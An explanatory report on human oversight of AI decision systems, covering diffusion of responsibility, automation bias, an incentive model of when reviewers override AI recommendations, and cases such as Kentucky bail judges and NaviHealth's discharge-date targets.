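# Organisational incentives and diffusion of responsibility in human oversight of AI systems

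## What is human oversight, and how does responsibility become diffuse?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor the system, judge its outputs and can intervene when something is wrong. Banks, hospitals, welfare offices and recruiters use it as a safeguard, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for uses of AI that the Act classes as high-risk. The people who do the checking (reviewers) usually work for the organisation that uses the system (the deployer) rather than the vendor that supplies it. Reviewers therefore work under an employer's targets and deadlines and share each decision with colleagues, managers and outside companies, and both conditions affect whether their checks correct errors.

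In a hypothetical case, a self-employed electrician applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's AI system reads the electrician's account statements, mistakes a late-paid invoice for lost income and recommends refusal. A loan officer looks at the recommendation for two minutes and agrees. The officer formally made the decision, but other people contributed to it. The officer's manager had set a quota of 200 files a day, and the compliance team had approved a procedure that counts a look at the summary screen as a review. The head of purchasing had bought the system without asking how often it errs on self-employed applicants. The vendor had chosen the score below which the system recommends refusal, and another company had supplied the underlying language model that misread the statements. None of them intended to refuse a sound borrower, and each can blame someone else for the error.

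Such chains are common. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability in applications built on large language models, lists much the same parties. It pairs each with the records others can use to question it: the model supplier's published evaluations, the developer's logs, the deployer's policies and the professional's sign-off. According to the review, no single party has a complete view of how the system behaves.

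### What counts as oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically someone with authority to influence its operation or effects. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, include the organisation in their working definition. They describe oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, often through distributed organisational structures and under regulatory and economic requirements. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. On this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

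The last clause of this definition is the most demanding. A bank may have a signature on every refusal, but its review may still be purely nominal, meaning that it exists on paper and has little chance of changing an outcome. The word "deliberate" also excludes an officer who happens to notice a mistake. To meet the definition, the bank has to give someone the job, train that person and fit the job into its structure.

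Reviewers can oversee a system at different times. The loan officer approves each output before it takes effect. A risk analyst at the same bank might track the running system's refusal rates each week and have the power to suspend it. An auditor might sample refused applications months later and decide them again. Gaube and colleagues make a related distinction by role between real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many cases and leads to retraining or redesign, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties.

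Each position limits what a reviewer can detect or correct. The officer could find the late invoice but could not learn from one file that the system refuses the self-employed unusually often. The analyst might see that pattern but never open the electrician's statements. The auditor has time to do both, but only after the electrician has lost the loan. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, concentrates on real-time review for this reason. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls this potentially the most consequential stage, because the operator can still step in before harm occurs. It adds that after-the-fact sampling can leave errors undiscovered for everyone outside the sample.

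### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be mitigating risk, and they identify four conditions a person must meet to achieve it.

The reviewer needs *causal power*, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A reviewer who has a broken stop button, or whose objections the office ignores by default, has only a "pseudo-option". The reviewer also needs *epistemic access*, which means knowing enough, though not everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. The third requirement is *self-control*, the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can undermine it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Finally, the reviewer needs *fitting intentions*, because a reviewer who has everything else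 but does not want to make the effort will not reduce any risk.

On this account, the first three conditions are exactly what makes a person morally responsible for an outcome, so Sterz and colleagues equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately don't specify what counts as "sufficient" or "fitting", since a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts of each.

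The EDPS restates the conditions but replaces self-control with *agency*, meaning that the operator must be able to override the system when appropriate. This shifts attention from the operator's state of mind to their standing in the organisation. An alert, well-rested operator may still let a bad recommendation through for fear of the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers in Polish job centres had formal authority to override an algorithm that sorted the unemployed into categories of support, yet some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides.

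Sterz and colleagues list factors that help or hinder each condition, and an employer's management decides a large share of them. For the bank, the list is roughly as follows.

| Condition | What could defeat it for the loan officer | What the bank decides |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The override option expires before the officer can use it | Permissions, time limits, which product to buy |
| Epistemic access | The screen shows a score and hides the statements | Minutes per file, training, access to documents |
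| Self-control or agency | Fatigue, or fear of a reprimand | Shift length, variety of work, treatment of dissent |
| Fitting intentions | The officer's bonus depends on volume | Targets, conflicting roles, what managers praise |

The bank does not directly control the interface, which the vendor designs, or its staff's conscientiousness, a trait that employers can select for but hardly create. Still, it influences all four conditions. The mapping is conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues say that parts of it need considerable empirical research, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a set of measured effects.

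Employers influence reviewers' intentions, which is easy to underrate because intentions seem private. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI system, either a version that mitigated bias or one that did not. Participants showed no tendency to follow the fair recommendations over the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness even when those interests were only implicit. This result concerns fairness, and reviewers may well respond differently to errors that also cost the company money.

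The scheme's conditions describe a single person, but organisations routinely divide them among several people. The loan officer can reverse the refusal but lacks the information. The analyst has some of the information but no say over individual files. By the formula, neither is effective or fully responsible for the outcome, although the bank as a whole had what it needed to get the decision right. Sterz and colleagues allow that several people can share responsibility, but for simplicity they leave out the responsibility of groups.

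### Cause, blame, answerability and law

"Responsible" has several meanings, and arguments about AI often switch between them. *Causal responsibility* means having contributed to the outcome. Everyone in the loan case has it, including the engineers at the model supplier who have never heard of the bank. *Moral responsibility* also requires the power, knowledge and self-control just described. The officer could have rejected the recommendation but had not seen the invoice. The manager arguably bears more moral responsibility, having had the authority to change the quota and every opportunity to work out what a person can check in two minutes.

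*Accountability* is having to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Chaturvedi and colleagues adopt the political scientist Mark Bovens's analysis, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum may ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The officer answers to the manager, the bank to its regulator, and the vendor to the bank as far as the contract provides. The electrician has the most reason to ask questions but may get no further than a complaints desk. Accountability does not presuppose fault, since an officer may have to justify a correct decision. Openness alone is not enough for accountability. If the bank published its error rates but no forum could act on them, the result would be what Chaturvedi and colleagues call "publication without consequence".

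*Liability* is a legal duty to pay, or to suffer a penalty, for harm. It need not match any of the other kinds of responsibility. A legal system may make the bank compensate the electrician even though no employee behaved badly, or it may impose no liability on a careless manager. Sterz and colleagues warn against reading their moral account as a legal one, because legal definitions of responsibility differ between countries and areas of law.

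### Two meanings of diffusion

When many parties share a decision, responsibility can become diffuse in two senses. Each participant may feel less of it, or outsiders may be unable to tell who bears it.

The classic evidence on the feeling of responsibility comes from Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They placed students in separate rooms at New York University for what they described as an intercom discussion, but the other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned being prone to seizures and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what the others were doing. Of the students who believed that only they could hear him, 85% went for help before his voice cut out. The figure fell to 62% with one other supposed listener and to 31% with four.

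The groups were small (13 students in the smallest and largest conditions), but the finding has held up. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) note in their meta-analysis, *The Bystander-Effect*, that many studies show people are less likely to help when others are present. The silent students did not seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. When asked later, the students said they did not think the other listeners had affected their behaviour.

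Darley and Latané proposed three mechanisms, and each has a counterpart in the bank. First, people share the duty to act, so each feels it less. The officer, for example, knows that the bank also has a compliance team. Second, they share any potential blame. Third, when people cannot observe one another, each can assume that somebody else is already dealing with the problem. The officer may assume that the vendor tested the system on self-employed applicants.

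A victim is not necessarily less likely to get help in a crowd. If each of *n* bystanders helps with probability *P*, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. Applying this to Darley and Latané's percentages for the moment the victim's voice cut out gives 85% with one bystander, 86% with two and 84% with five. The larger number of bystanders almost exactly offsets each one's lower chance of helping, but help comes later. At 45 seconds into the seizure, the chance was about 50% with one bystander and zero with five.

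Evidence from real streets is more encouraging still. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) examined surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds of an intervention by about 10%. The paper also notes that later work has questioned the story behind the original bystander research, that 38 people watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York and did nothing.

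The bank resembles the intercom setting more closely than the street, because the loan officer cannot watch the compliance team at work and the vendor does not see the two-minute reviews, while people on a street can see the fight and one another. The comparison is still loose, since the bank pays the officer to check and nobody pays a passer-by to break up a fight. Social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one's own, is a related effect that does not require an emergency. Gaube and colleagues documented an imagined hiring system in detail and found, by writing down the roles and decision thresholds, that responsibility could diffuse between two formally designated overseers. This was an exercise on paper, but it shows how the problem can persist even when duties are formally assigned.

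A separate literature addresses the difficulty outsiders have in assigning responsibility. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to government decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He called this the "problem of many hands". Thompson rejected two usual answers, which are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the whole group. He preferred to ask what each person caused and willed.

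*Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) argues against blaming only the organisation. If the organisation alone is responsible, its staff are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did. Individuals will bear many of the consequences anyway, and they will have to carry out the repairs. Thompson also argues that accountability should match responsibility, because sanctions are less likely to work on people who cannot reasonably see themselves as responsible for the outcome.

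Thompson thinks much of the confusion about responsibility comes from describing the harm too broadly. Perhaps no one person caused "unfair lending", but it is much easier to say who set the quota, or who bought the system without asking for its error rates. Ignorance also becomes a weaker excuse. The manager need not have foreseen that this officer would skip this invoice, since any competent manager should expect hurried staff to skip documents. Some harm may still be unaccounted for, because the harm an organisation does can exceed the sum of its members' faults. For that remainder, Thompson proposes naming particular people to oversee the organisation's design, who will be answerable if they neglect it. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, are more optimistic about the original puzzle and think it too quick to conclude that individual responsibility fails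 in principle when several people act together.

The two kinds of diffusion can occur separately. A bank may print the loan officer's name on every refusal, so that outsiders know whom to ask, while the officer feels that the machine decided. An officer may also feel fully responsible for each decision in an organisation where no regulator can work out who is responsible. Naming the officer can also lead outsiders to blame the wrong person, making the officer a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control.

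### Automation bias and bad incentives

A reviewer might let a wrong recommendation stand because responsibility is diffuse, or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. Sterz and colleagues quote a standard formulation, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias grows more likely as the system grows more reliable, because people who see no errors for long stretches learn to treat checking as wasted effort. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey named this process "learned carelessness". Automation bias also affects experts. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience.

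Reviewers who respond to bad incentives differ from those who fail to notice a problem. Suppose the loan officer notices the late invoice, but an override requires a written report that takes twenty minutes, and the quota stays at 200. Clicking "agree" is then a sensible choice given what the bank rewards, and training the officer to distrust the machine would not change those incentives. Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance separately from the limits of human cognition, which such targets can make worse.

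This distinction is hard to draw in practice. Sterz and colleagues point out that it can be rational to turn one's attention away from a system that nearly always works. An officer with two minutes per file may never look for the invoice because finding it would only cause trouble. An external audit of VioGén, the system Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. That figure does not show why they followed it. They may have trusted a good tool with good reason, stopped checking, or seen mistakes and judged that an override was not worth the trouble.

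## When does it pay a reviewer to overrule the AI?

A small model can show when a reviewer, such as a Spanish officer using VioGén, has less to lose by accepting a recommendation than by overruling it, and why accepting it can still lead to large losses for the employer. The model's numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real workplace. It also assumes that reviewers weigh expected losses, which people do imperfectly at best.

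### The override threshold

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to pick out scans that need no follow-up, and a doctor reviews each recommendation. Four quantities bear on the doctor's choice:

- *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, given what the doctor knows.
- *A* is the loss from accepting a wrong recommendation.
- *R* is the loss from overriding a right one.
- *c* is the effort of overriding.

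Accepting costs *pA* on average. Overriding costs *c* for certain, plus *R* whenever the recommendation was right, which comes to (1 − *p*)*R* + *c*. Overriding pays when *pA* is the larger sum, and rearranging gives

*p* > (*R* + *c*) / (*A* + *R*).

Suppose the hospital counts a missed tumour as a loss of 100 units, an unnecessary recall as 10 and the effort of an override as 1. The threshold is then 11/110, or 10%, so the hospital would want the doctor to recall any patient whose chance of having a tumour is higher than that.

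The doctor's own losses are different. A missed tumour may surface years later in another clinic, and the hospital traces only one in ten back to the person who cleared the scan, so *A* falls to 10. Unnecessary recalls appear in the monthly figures, and managers hold them against the doctor, so *R* is 20. With *c* still at 1, the doctor's threshold is 21/30, or 70%.

A scan with a 40% chance of AI error falls between the two thresholds. On average, the hospital would lose 40 units if the doctor accepted the recommendation and 7 if the doctor overrode it. The doctor would lose 4 units by accepting it and 13 by overriding it, and so might accept it without trusting the AI.

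| Whose losses | *A* | *R* | *c* | Overriding pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 100 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Doctor | 10 | 20 | 1 | 70% |
| Doctor, if managers penalised unnecessary recalls half as much | 10 | 10 | 1 | 55% |
| Doctor, if the hospital traced every missed tumour | 100 | 20 | 1 | 17.5% |
| Doctor, if each override required a long report | 10 | 20 | 10 | 100% |

With these numbers, better tracing lowers the doctor's threshold for overriding far more than gentler treatment of overrides does. The last row shows that once the effort of overriding equals the loss from accepting an error, the doctor never gains by overriding, even when certain that the recommendation is wrong. Making both penalties ten times as harsh (*A* = 100, *R* = 200) would lower the threshold only from 70% to 67%, because the threshold depends mostly on the relative size of the two penalties.

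So far, the doctor has already suspected an error. Usually the doctor has no suspicion and must decide whether to check the recommendation carefully at all. If 1% of recommendations are wrong and a careful check catches 80% of the errors, each check prevents 0.008 errors on average. This is worth 0.8 units to the hospital and 0.08 to the doctor, before subtracting a little for the overrides that follow. If both value the time a check takes at 0.5 units, the doctor will skip a check that the hospital wants done.

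Checks also raise false alarms, which weaken the doctor's incentive to check. Suppose the careful check wrongly casts doubt on 1% of sound recommendations. Because sound recommendations are so common, an alarm then means only a 45% chance of a real error. The hospital would want an override at 45%, but the doctor, whose threshold is 70%, would still accept the recommendation. The doctor then gains nothing from checking, even if it takes no time, because no result would change the decision.

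The model allows for conscience. Many doctors would be deeply distressed by missing a tumour, which gives them a higher *A* than the hospital's records imply. How much reviewers' decisions change when only the personal consequences change is therefore an empirical question.

### Bail judges in Kentucky

The best evidence comes from American courts. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied Kentucky judges who decided by telephone, usually within minutes, whether people under arrest had to put up money to leave jail. Court officers scored each defendant on a checklist, mostly of criminal history, and could tell the judge whether the risk of a new arrest or a missed court date was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a state law kept the scoring the same but added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. A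 judge who disagreed only had to give the officer a reason, which could be as brief as "flight risk".

This lets us separate two effects that usually occur together. If a recommendation matters only because it carries information, judges who already heard the risk levels should have kept deciding as before. Albright proposes instead that recommendations change the consequences a judge faces for a mistake, because a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point to the legislature's advice. In the override model, the recommendation lowers *A* without changing *p*.

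Judges did change their decisions. Across about 131,000 cases, Albright compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points in the first group, from a base of 31%. Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the high-risk cut-off, before and after the law, and found that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by about 6 percentage points, from a base of 16%.

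The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which had been optional, so some judges may have received new information. Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself accounts for an increase of between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or roughly 30–40%. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for defendants facing minor charges with no risk factors. These defendants were obviously low-risk with or without a label, so this rise also suggests that the recommendation itself had an effect.

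There is strong evidence that the recommendations influenced judges, but weaker evidence that they did so by shielding judges from blame. Albright infers this shielding effect from a model of what judges stand to lose from their decisions, and had no measure of what the judges feared. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because it came in a statute and they thought they ought to follow the legislature. Albright does offer anecdotes that support the blame explanation, including New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. The tool was also a points checklist, very different from current AI systems, though a judge's wish for protection from blame depends little on how the score was produced.

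Protection from blame also had a limited effect. After the law, judges still required money bail in about half of the cases where the state had advised against it. People who disagree with a recommendation do override it when doing so takes only a few spoken words.

Recommendations can also have the opposite effect, making it riskier to depart from them. Albright quotes a school therapist on software that flags students at risk: "You have this thing telling you someone is high risk". The therapist meant that letting the student go after such a warning would be hard to defend. The warning raises *R*, the loss if the therapist overrides it and it proves right.

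*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) tested whether public scrutiny leads judges to use these recommendations better. Judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct changed little. This pattern fits a temporary fear of being blamed for ignoring a warning better than it fits a correction of earlier carelessness, since one would expect a correction to improve results somewhat and some of that improvement to last.

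### Reasons for disagreeing only

Kentucky asked for reasons only from judges who departed from the recommendation. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, built a similar rule into Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool that recommends immigration cases for officials to act on. Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained documents about IPIC, found that officials must explain a decision to reject a recommendation but not a decision to accept one. In a statement that Privacy International published, representatives of migrants whose cases involved the tool complained that officials sometimes accept its recommendations without giving any reasons.

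If writing the explanation raises the effort of an override from 1 to 5, a reviewer with the doctor's other losses needs an 83% chance that the AI is wrong before overriding it, up from 70%. If officials had to write an equally long explanation for agreeing, the extra effort would cancel out and the threshold would return to 70%. Equal paperwork would slow everyone down, though, and it would not change the losses that put the threshold at 70%.

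An organisation can have good reasons for requiring reviewers to explain rejections but not acceptances. Written rejections show developers where a tool fails, and they make it harder for an official to override out of prejudice or whim. But the organisation could collect the same information through a drop-down menu or from a sample of cases, with much less work for the reviewer who disagrees. And when a reviewer accepts a recommendation without giving reasons, a later investigator cannot tell whether they considered it or agreed by reflex.

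The Home Office and its critics disagree about how much depends on the tool, IPIC. According to Privacy International, training materials refer to recommendations about deportations, the EU Settlement Scheme and immigration bail conditions. In a freedom-of-information case before the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, the Home Office said that it does not apply IPIC's rules to decisions to impose removal directions, grant immigration bail or set bail conditions. It also said that it checks random samples of data from the tool's features and rules every year. Privacy International took the dispute to the same regulator in August 2025 in its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*.

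On either account, the rule makes agreeing with the AI easier than overruling it. Measuring how many wrong recommendations officials accept as a result would require a comparison with officials who had to justify agreeing as well as overruling.

### Making the reviewer answer for the decision

The natural remedy in the model is to raise *A* by holding reviewers accountable for the errors they let through. Psychologists began testing this in simulated cockpits in the 1990s, after finding that people defer to automation even when they have everything they need to detect its mistakes.

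*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simulated flight task. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but their gauges never were. The aid made six recommendations that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Only one student followed none.

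This probably had more to do with whether the students chose to check the gauges than with blind faith in the aid, since they put its accuracy at about 82% when it was really 94%. Checking a gauge took attention away from their other task, which was to keep a cursor on a moving target throughout. They also had some reason to rely on the aid, because students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

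Accountability helped in some later tests. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people made fewer errors of this kind when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In a thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins cites that experiment and a smaller one as evidence that accountability improves performance. In the smaller experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) gave 52 students a simulated combat task and an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time.

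Professional pilots were harder to influence through accountability. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots through flight scenarios in which they could miss a problem or follow a bad automated cue. Making some of them accountable had no significant effect on performance. When the researchers afterwards compared pilots by how accountable they felt, those who felt strongly accountable made fewer errors.

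That second comparison is suggestive, but the researchers made it after the experiment and had not randomly assigned how accountable the pilots felt. Careful pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, with neither causing the other. The failed assignment is easier to interpret, because a working pilot already has a licence, a reputation and passengers to think about, so an experimenter's request for an explanation adds little to *A*, whereas the same request may be the only reason to care for a student with nothing at stake.

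Telling people that they are responsible seems to do even less. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked participants to choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some received only general information about the system, some were also told that it could make errors, and others were told that the decision was their responsibility. People who checked more chose better applicants. The warning about errors increased checking, but the reminder about responsibility did not, although the researchers had expected it to.

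The override model may explain the difference. A warning raises the reviewer's estimate of *p*, so a check looks more worthwhile. A sentence about responsibility changes none of the losses unless someone will ask about the decision later. Many organisations nevertheless rely on such a sentence, in a policy document or beside the "approve" button.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) adds support for warnings. In its experiments, non-experts adopted less of an AI system's bias in a simulated medical task after being warned that the system could err. But both studies measured behaviour in a short session, and a warning that a reviewer reads every morning may lose its effect after a month without a visible error.

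Accountability can make people work harder without making them more independent. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* describes an experiment in which 40 people managed resources together with an AI agent. The half who expected to justify their strategy took more time and shared more with the agent. Sharing was cooperative in that game. When a reviewer's boss likes the new system, going along with it may be the easiest decision to justify.

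### Answering for the method or for the result

It therefore matters whether a manager judges the reviewer on following the right steps (process accountability) or on how the decision turned out (outcome accountability). Psychologists had mostly favoured process accountability, arguing that people judged on results become anxious and cling to earlier mistakes.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested accountability for reasoning and accountability for accuracy in a ten-month forecasting tournament. More than a thousand volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile test. The organisers trained them all in the same guidelines, then scored them on the quality of their reasoning, on their accuracy, or on an equal mix.

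Forecasters judged on accuracy alone (outcome accountability) produced the most accurate forecasts. On the Brier scale, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible, their averaged forecasts scored 0.28, compared with 0.30 under a mixture of outcome and process accountability and 0.33 under process accountability alone. The gap widened over the season. Forecasters with no accountability did worse, at 0.41, but that comparison is less secure because the organisers had recruited them differently and given them no training.

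Chang and colleagues explain why process accountability can disappoint. Following standard practice is politically prudent because a person whose forecast fails can still say that they did everything the guidelines required. Albright suspects the Kentucky recommendation gave judges much the same protection. If the hospital's approved procedure is to consult the AI, a doctor who accepts a wrong recommendation has still followed the procedure.

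The one clear advantage of process accountability was that forecasters who had to defend their reasoning wrote explanations that more often persuaded others to revise their forecasts, and most of those revisions were improvements. If an organisation scored its reviewers only on results, they would learn less from one another.

AI review also differs from forecasting in that reviewers often never learn whether they were right. Every question in the tournament had a definite answer, and forecasters learned it within months. If the loan officer wrongly refuses the electrician, the bank will not see the repayments the electrician would have made, but a wrongly approved loan ends in a default with the officer's name on the file. Albright points to the same imbalance in bail, where nobody can tell whether a person in jail would have behaved well outside.

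Outcome accountability then raises *A* for one kind of error and leaves the other with almost no consequences for the officer. An officer who answers only for defaults has good reason to question the AI's approvals but little reason to question its refusals. To hold the officer equally accountable for both kinds of error, the bank would also need evidence about refusals, for instance by having someone re-examine a random sample of them. Otherwise, better tracking of results could make the officer more careful but leave applicants like the electrician worse off.

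### Harsh errors and lenient errors

Reviewers can treat the two kinds of error differently even without such pressure. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. The researchers had chosen this mark, which was always wrong, but they attributed it to a human colleague for some teachers and to an AI grader for the rest.

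They varied the direction of the error by changing the student's work. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The teachers saw a list of which answers were right, and each then entered their own mark.

When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from an AI corrected less of the error. Their marks were about 1.6 points from the fair one, compared with 1.4 for teachers who believed it came from a colleague. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that the remaining error was 22% larger under the AI label. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no statistically significant difference.

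The teachers did not handle generous errors well either. In the lenient version, their marks were still off by 1.8 to 1.9 points on average under either label, more than in the harsh version. The AI label made a difference only for harsh marks, but teachers under both labels were reluctant to take marks away from a student.

The override model explains little of this. The answer key brought *p* close to 1, changing the mark took a keystroke, and nobody would reprimand a teacher for it. Under the model, every teacher should have given the fair mark. The rest comes from some deference that incentives did not create, and perhaps from an ordinary tendency to stay near a number already on the page.

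The researchers also asked the teachers what they thought of the grader. In the harsh case, the researchers attribute much of the label's effect to how able and how responsible the grader seemed. Teachers who held the AI responsible for the mark appear to have felt less need to correct it, which would be consistent with diffusion of responsibility. But the teachers gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so the ratings may partly be justifications. The paper's summary also shows that teachers scored the AI lower than the human in both versions, which fits poorly with its claim that the AI's apparent competence persuaded them.

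*Warning people about the risk of AI error* found no sign that the type of error affected people's willingness to follow the AI. But its participants were not doctors, and because the task only imitated medicine, they may have cared equally about false alarms and missed cases. The type of error may matter more to reviewers such as teachers, who have firm views about undeserved marks.

### When reviewers override too readily

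Reviewers can defer too much to AI, but they also discount good advice. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and access to the predictions did not improve their performance on average. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came from the same patient.

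Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a similar pattern in online fact-checking, where people responded too weakly to the AI's predictions. People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, which is closer to complacency. These findings are compatible because a person may barely investigate a claim that the AI marks as certainly true, then trust their own hasty search over the AI's better prediction on a harder claim.

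The weak response came mainly from people's overconfidence in their own information. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, the researchers contrast this with "AI neglect", in which people act as if the AI were less accurate than it is. An employer that publishes the AI's accuracy could therefore correct AI neglect but leave people just as overconfident in their own judgment.

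Overconfidence also limits what better incentives can do. Suppose the hospital corrects all its penalties, so that the doctor overrides when at least 10% sure that the AI is wrong, as the hospital would wish. The doctor feels 40% sure that the AI is wrong about a scan, when the true chance is 5%, and so overrides the AI. Overriding costs the hospital 10.5 units on average, while accepting would have cost 5. Under the old penalties, the same doctor would have needed to be 70% sure to override, and so would have accepted the recommendation, which was probably correct.

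## How do performance targets and savings goals change reviewers' decisions?

An employer can change reviewers' incentives by scoring them on a number, without altering the AI system or the rules for overriding it. If an insurer grades its staff on keeping patients' stays in care short, each extra day a reviewer allows slightly worsens that reviewer's score. The best-documented target of this kind comes from NaviHealth, which manages older Americans' care after they leave hospital.

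NaviHealth works for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to traditional Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. More than 31 million people use these plans. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, bought NaviHealth in 2020. Most of what the public knows about NaviHealth's targets comes from 2023 articles by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT, collected on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The reporters relied on internal documents and interviews with former employees, nearly all of them anonymous.

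### From prediction to denial

NaviHealth's tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home. A case manager enters the diagnosis and other medical problems, then answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to get to the toilet. The software compares the patient with similar people in a database of six million and sets a target discharge date. For one man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease, it estimated a stay of 17 days.

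A predicted discharge date becomes a recommendation only when the insurer treats it as the day to stop paying. A reviewer who lets the patient stay longer is then overriding that recommendation.

Case managers, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, collect the records, run the tool and follow the patient's progress. They then press for more care or recommend a denial, and a physician makes the final decision. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing, describes the same two-tier structure, in which a case manager (the company's term is "care coordinator") may approve further care but may not deny it. The case manager must refer doubtful cases to a physician, who reviews the patient's clinical information individually. At the time of the filing, NaviHealth had about 2,000 care coordinators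 and 122 of these physicians, or roughly 16 coordinators per physician.

On paper, this arrangement favours the patient, because a single therapist can extend a stay but only a doctor can end payment. The Home Office's immigration tool does the opposite, giving extra work to the official who disagrees with it. But former case managers told STAT that most of their requests for longer stays failed and that staff were wary of making them. This is hard to reconcile with therapists being free to approve longer stays, unless managers discouraged them from doing so.

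### 101 days for ten patients

For 2022, NaviHealth set case managers a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 3% of the days that nH Predict had projected. For 2023, it narrowed the margin to less than 1%. The percentage applied to the combined total for all of a case manager's patients. If nH Predict projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could add up to 103 days under the 2022 target but had to total fewer than 101 under the 2023 target.

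The target leaves only one spare day among ten patients. If one of them needs five more days of intravenous antibiotics, the case manager must get the other nine out a total of four days early to stay on target, even if they aren't ready. An extra day counts the same whether or not the patient needed it, so the target works like *c* in the override model, a penalty on every override, including the correct ones.

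The 2023 target did have some slack because it counted "short stays", in which a patient chooses to recover at home or quickly returns to hospital. If a patient projected to stay ten days relapses on day three, the case manager can use the remaining seven days for other patients. This meant that a return to hospital, often a sign that something had gone wrong, improved the score.

Luck matters too. Suppose that nH Predict is right on average, that the average stay is 17 days and that individual stays vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of eight days. A case manager with 27 patients at a time would see about 50 a month, or 600 a year. If every patient left on exactly the right day, the case manager would still miss the target this often by chance:

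| Period | Patients | Misses a 3% target | Misses a 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 50 | 33% | 44% |
| One year | 600 | 6% | 30% |

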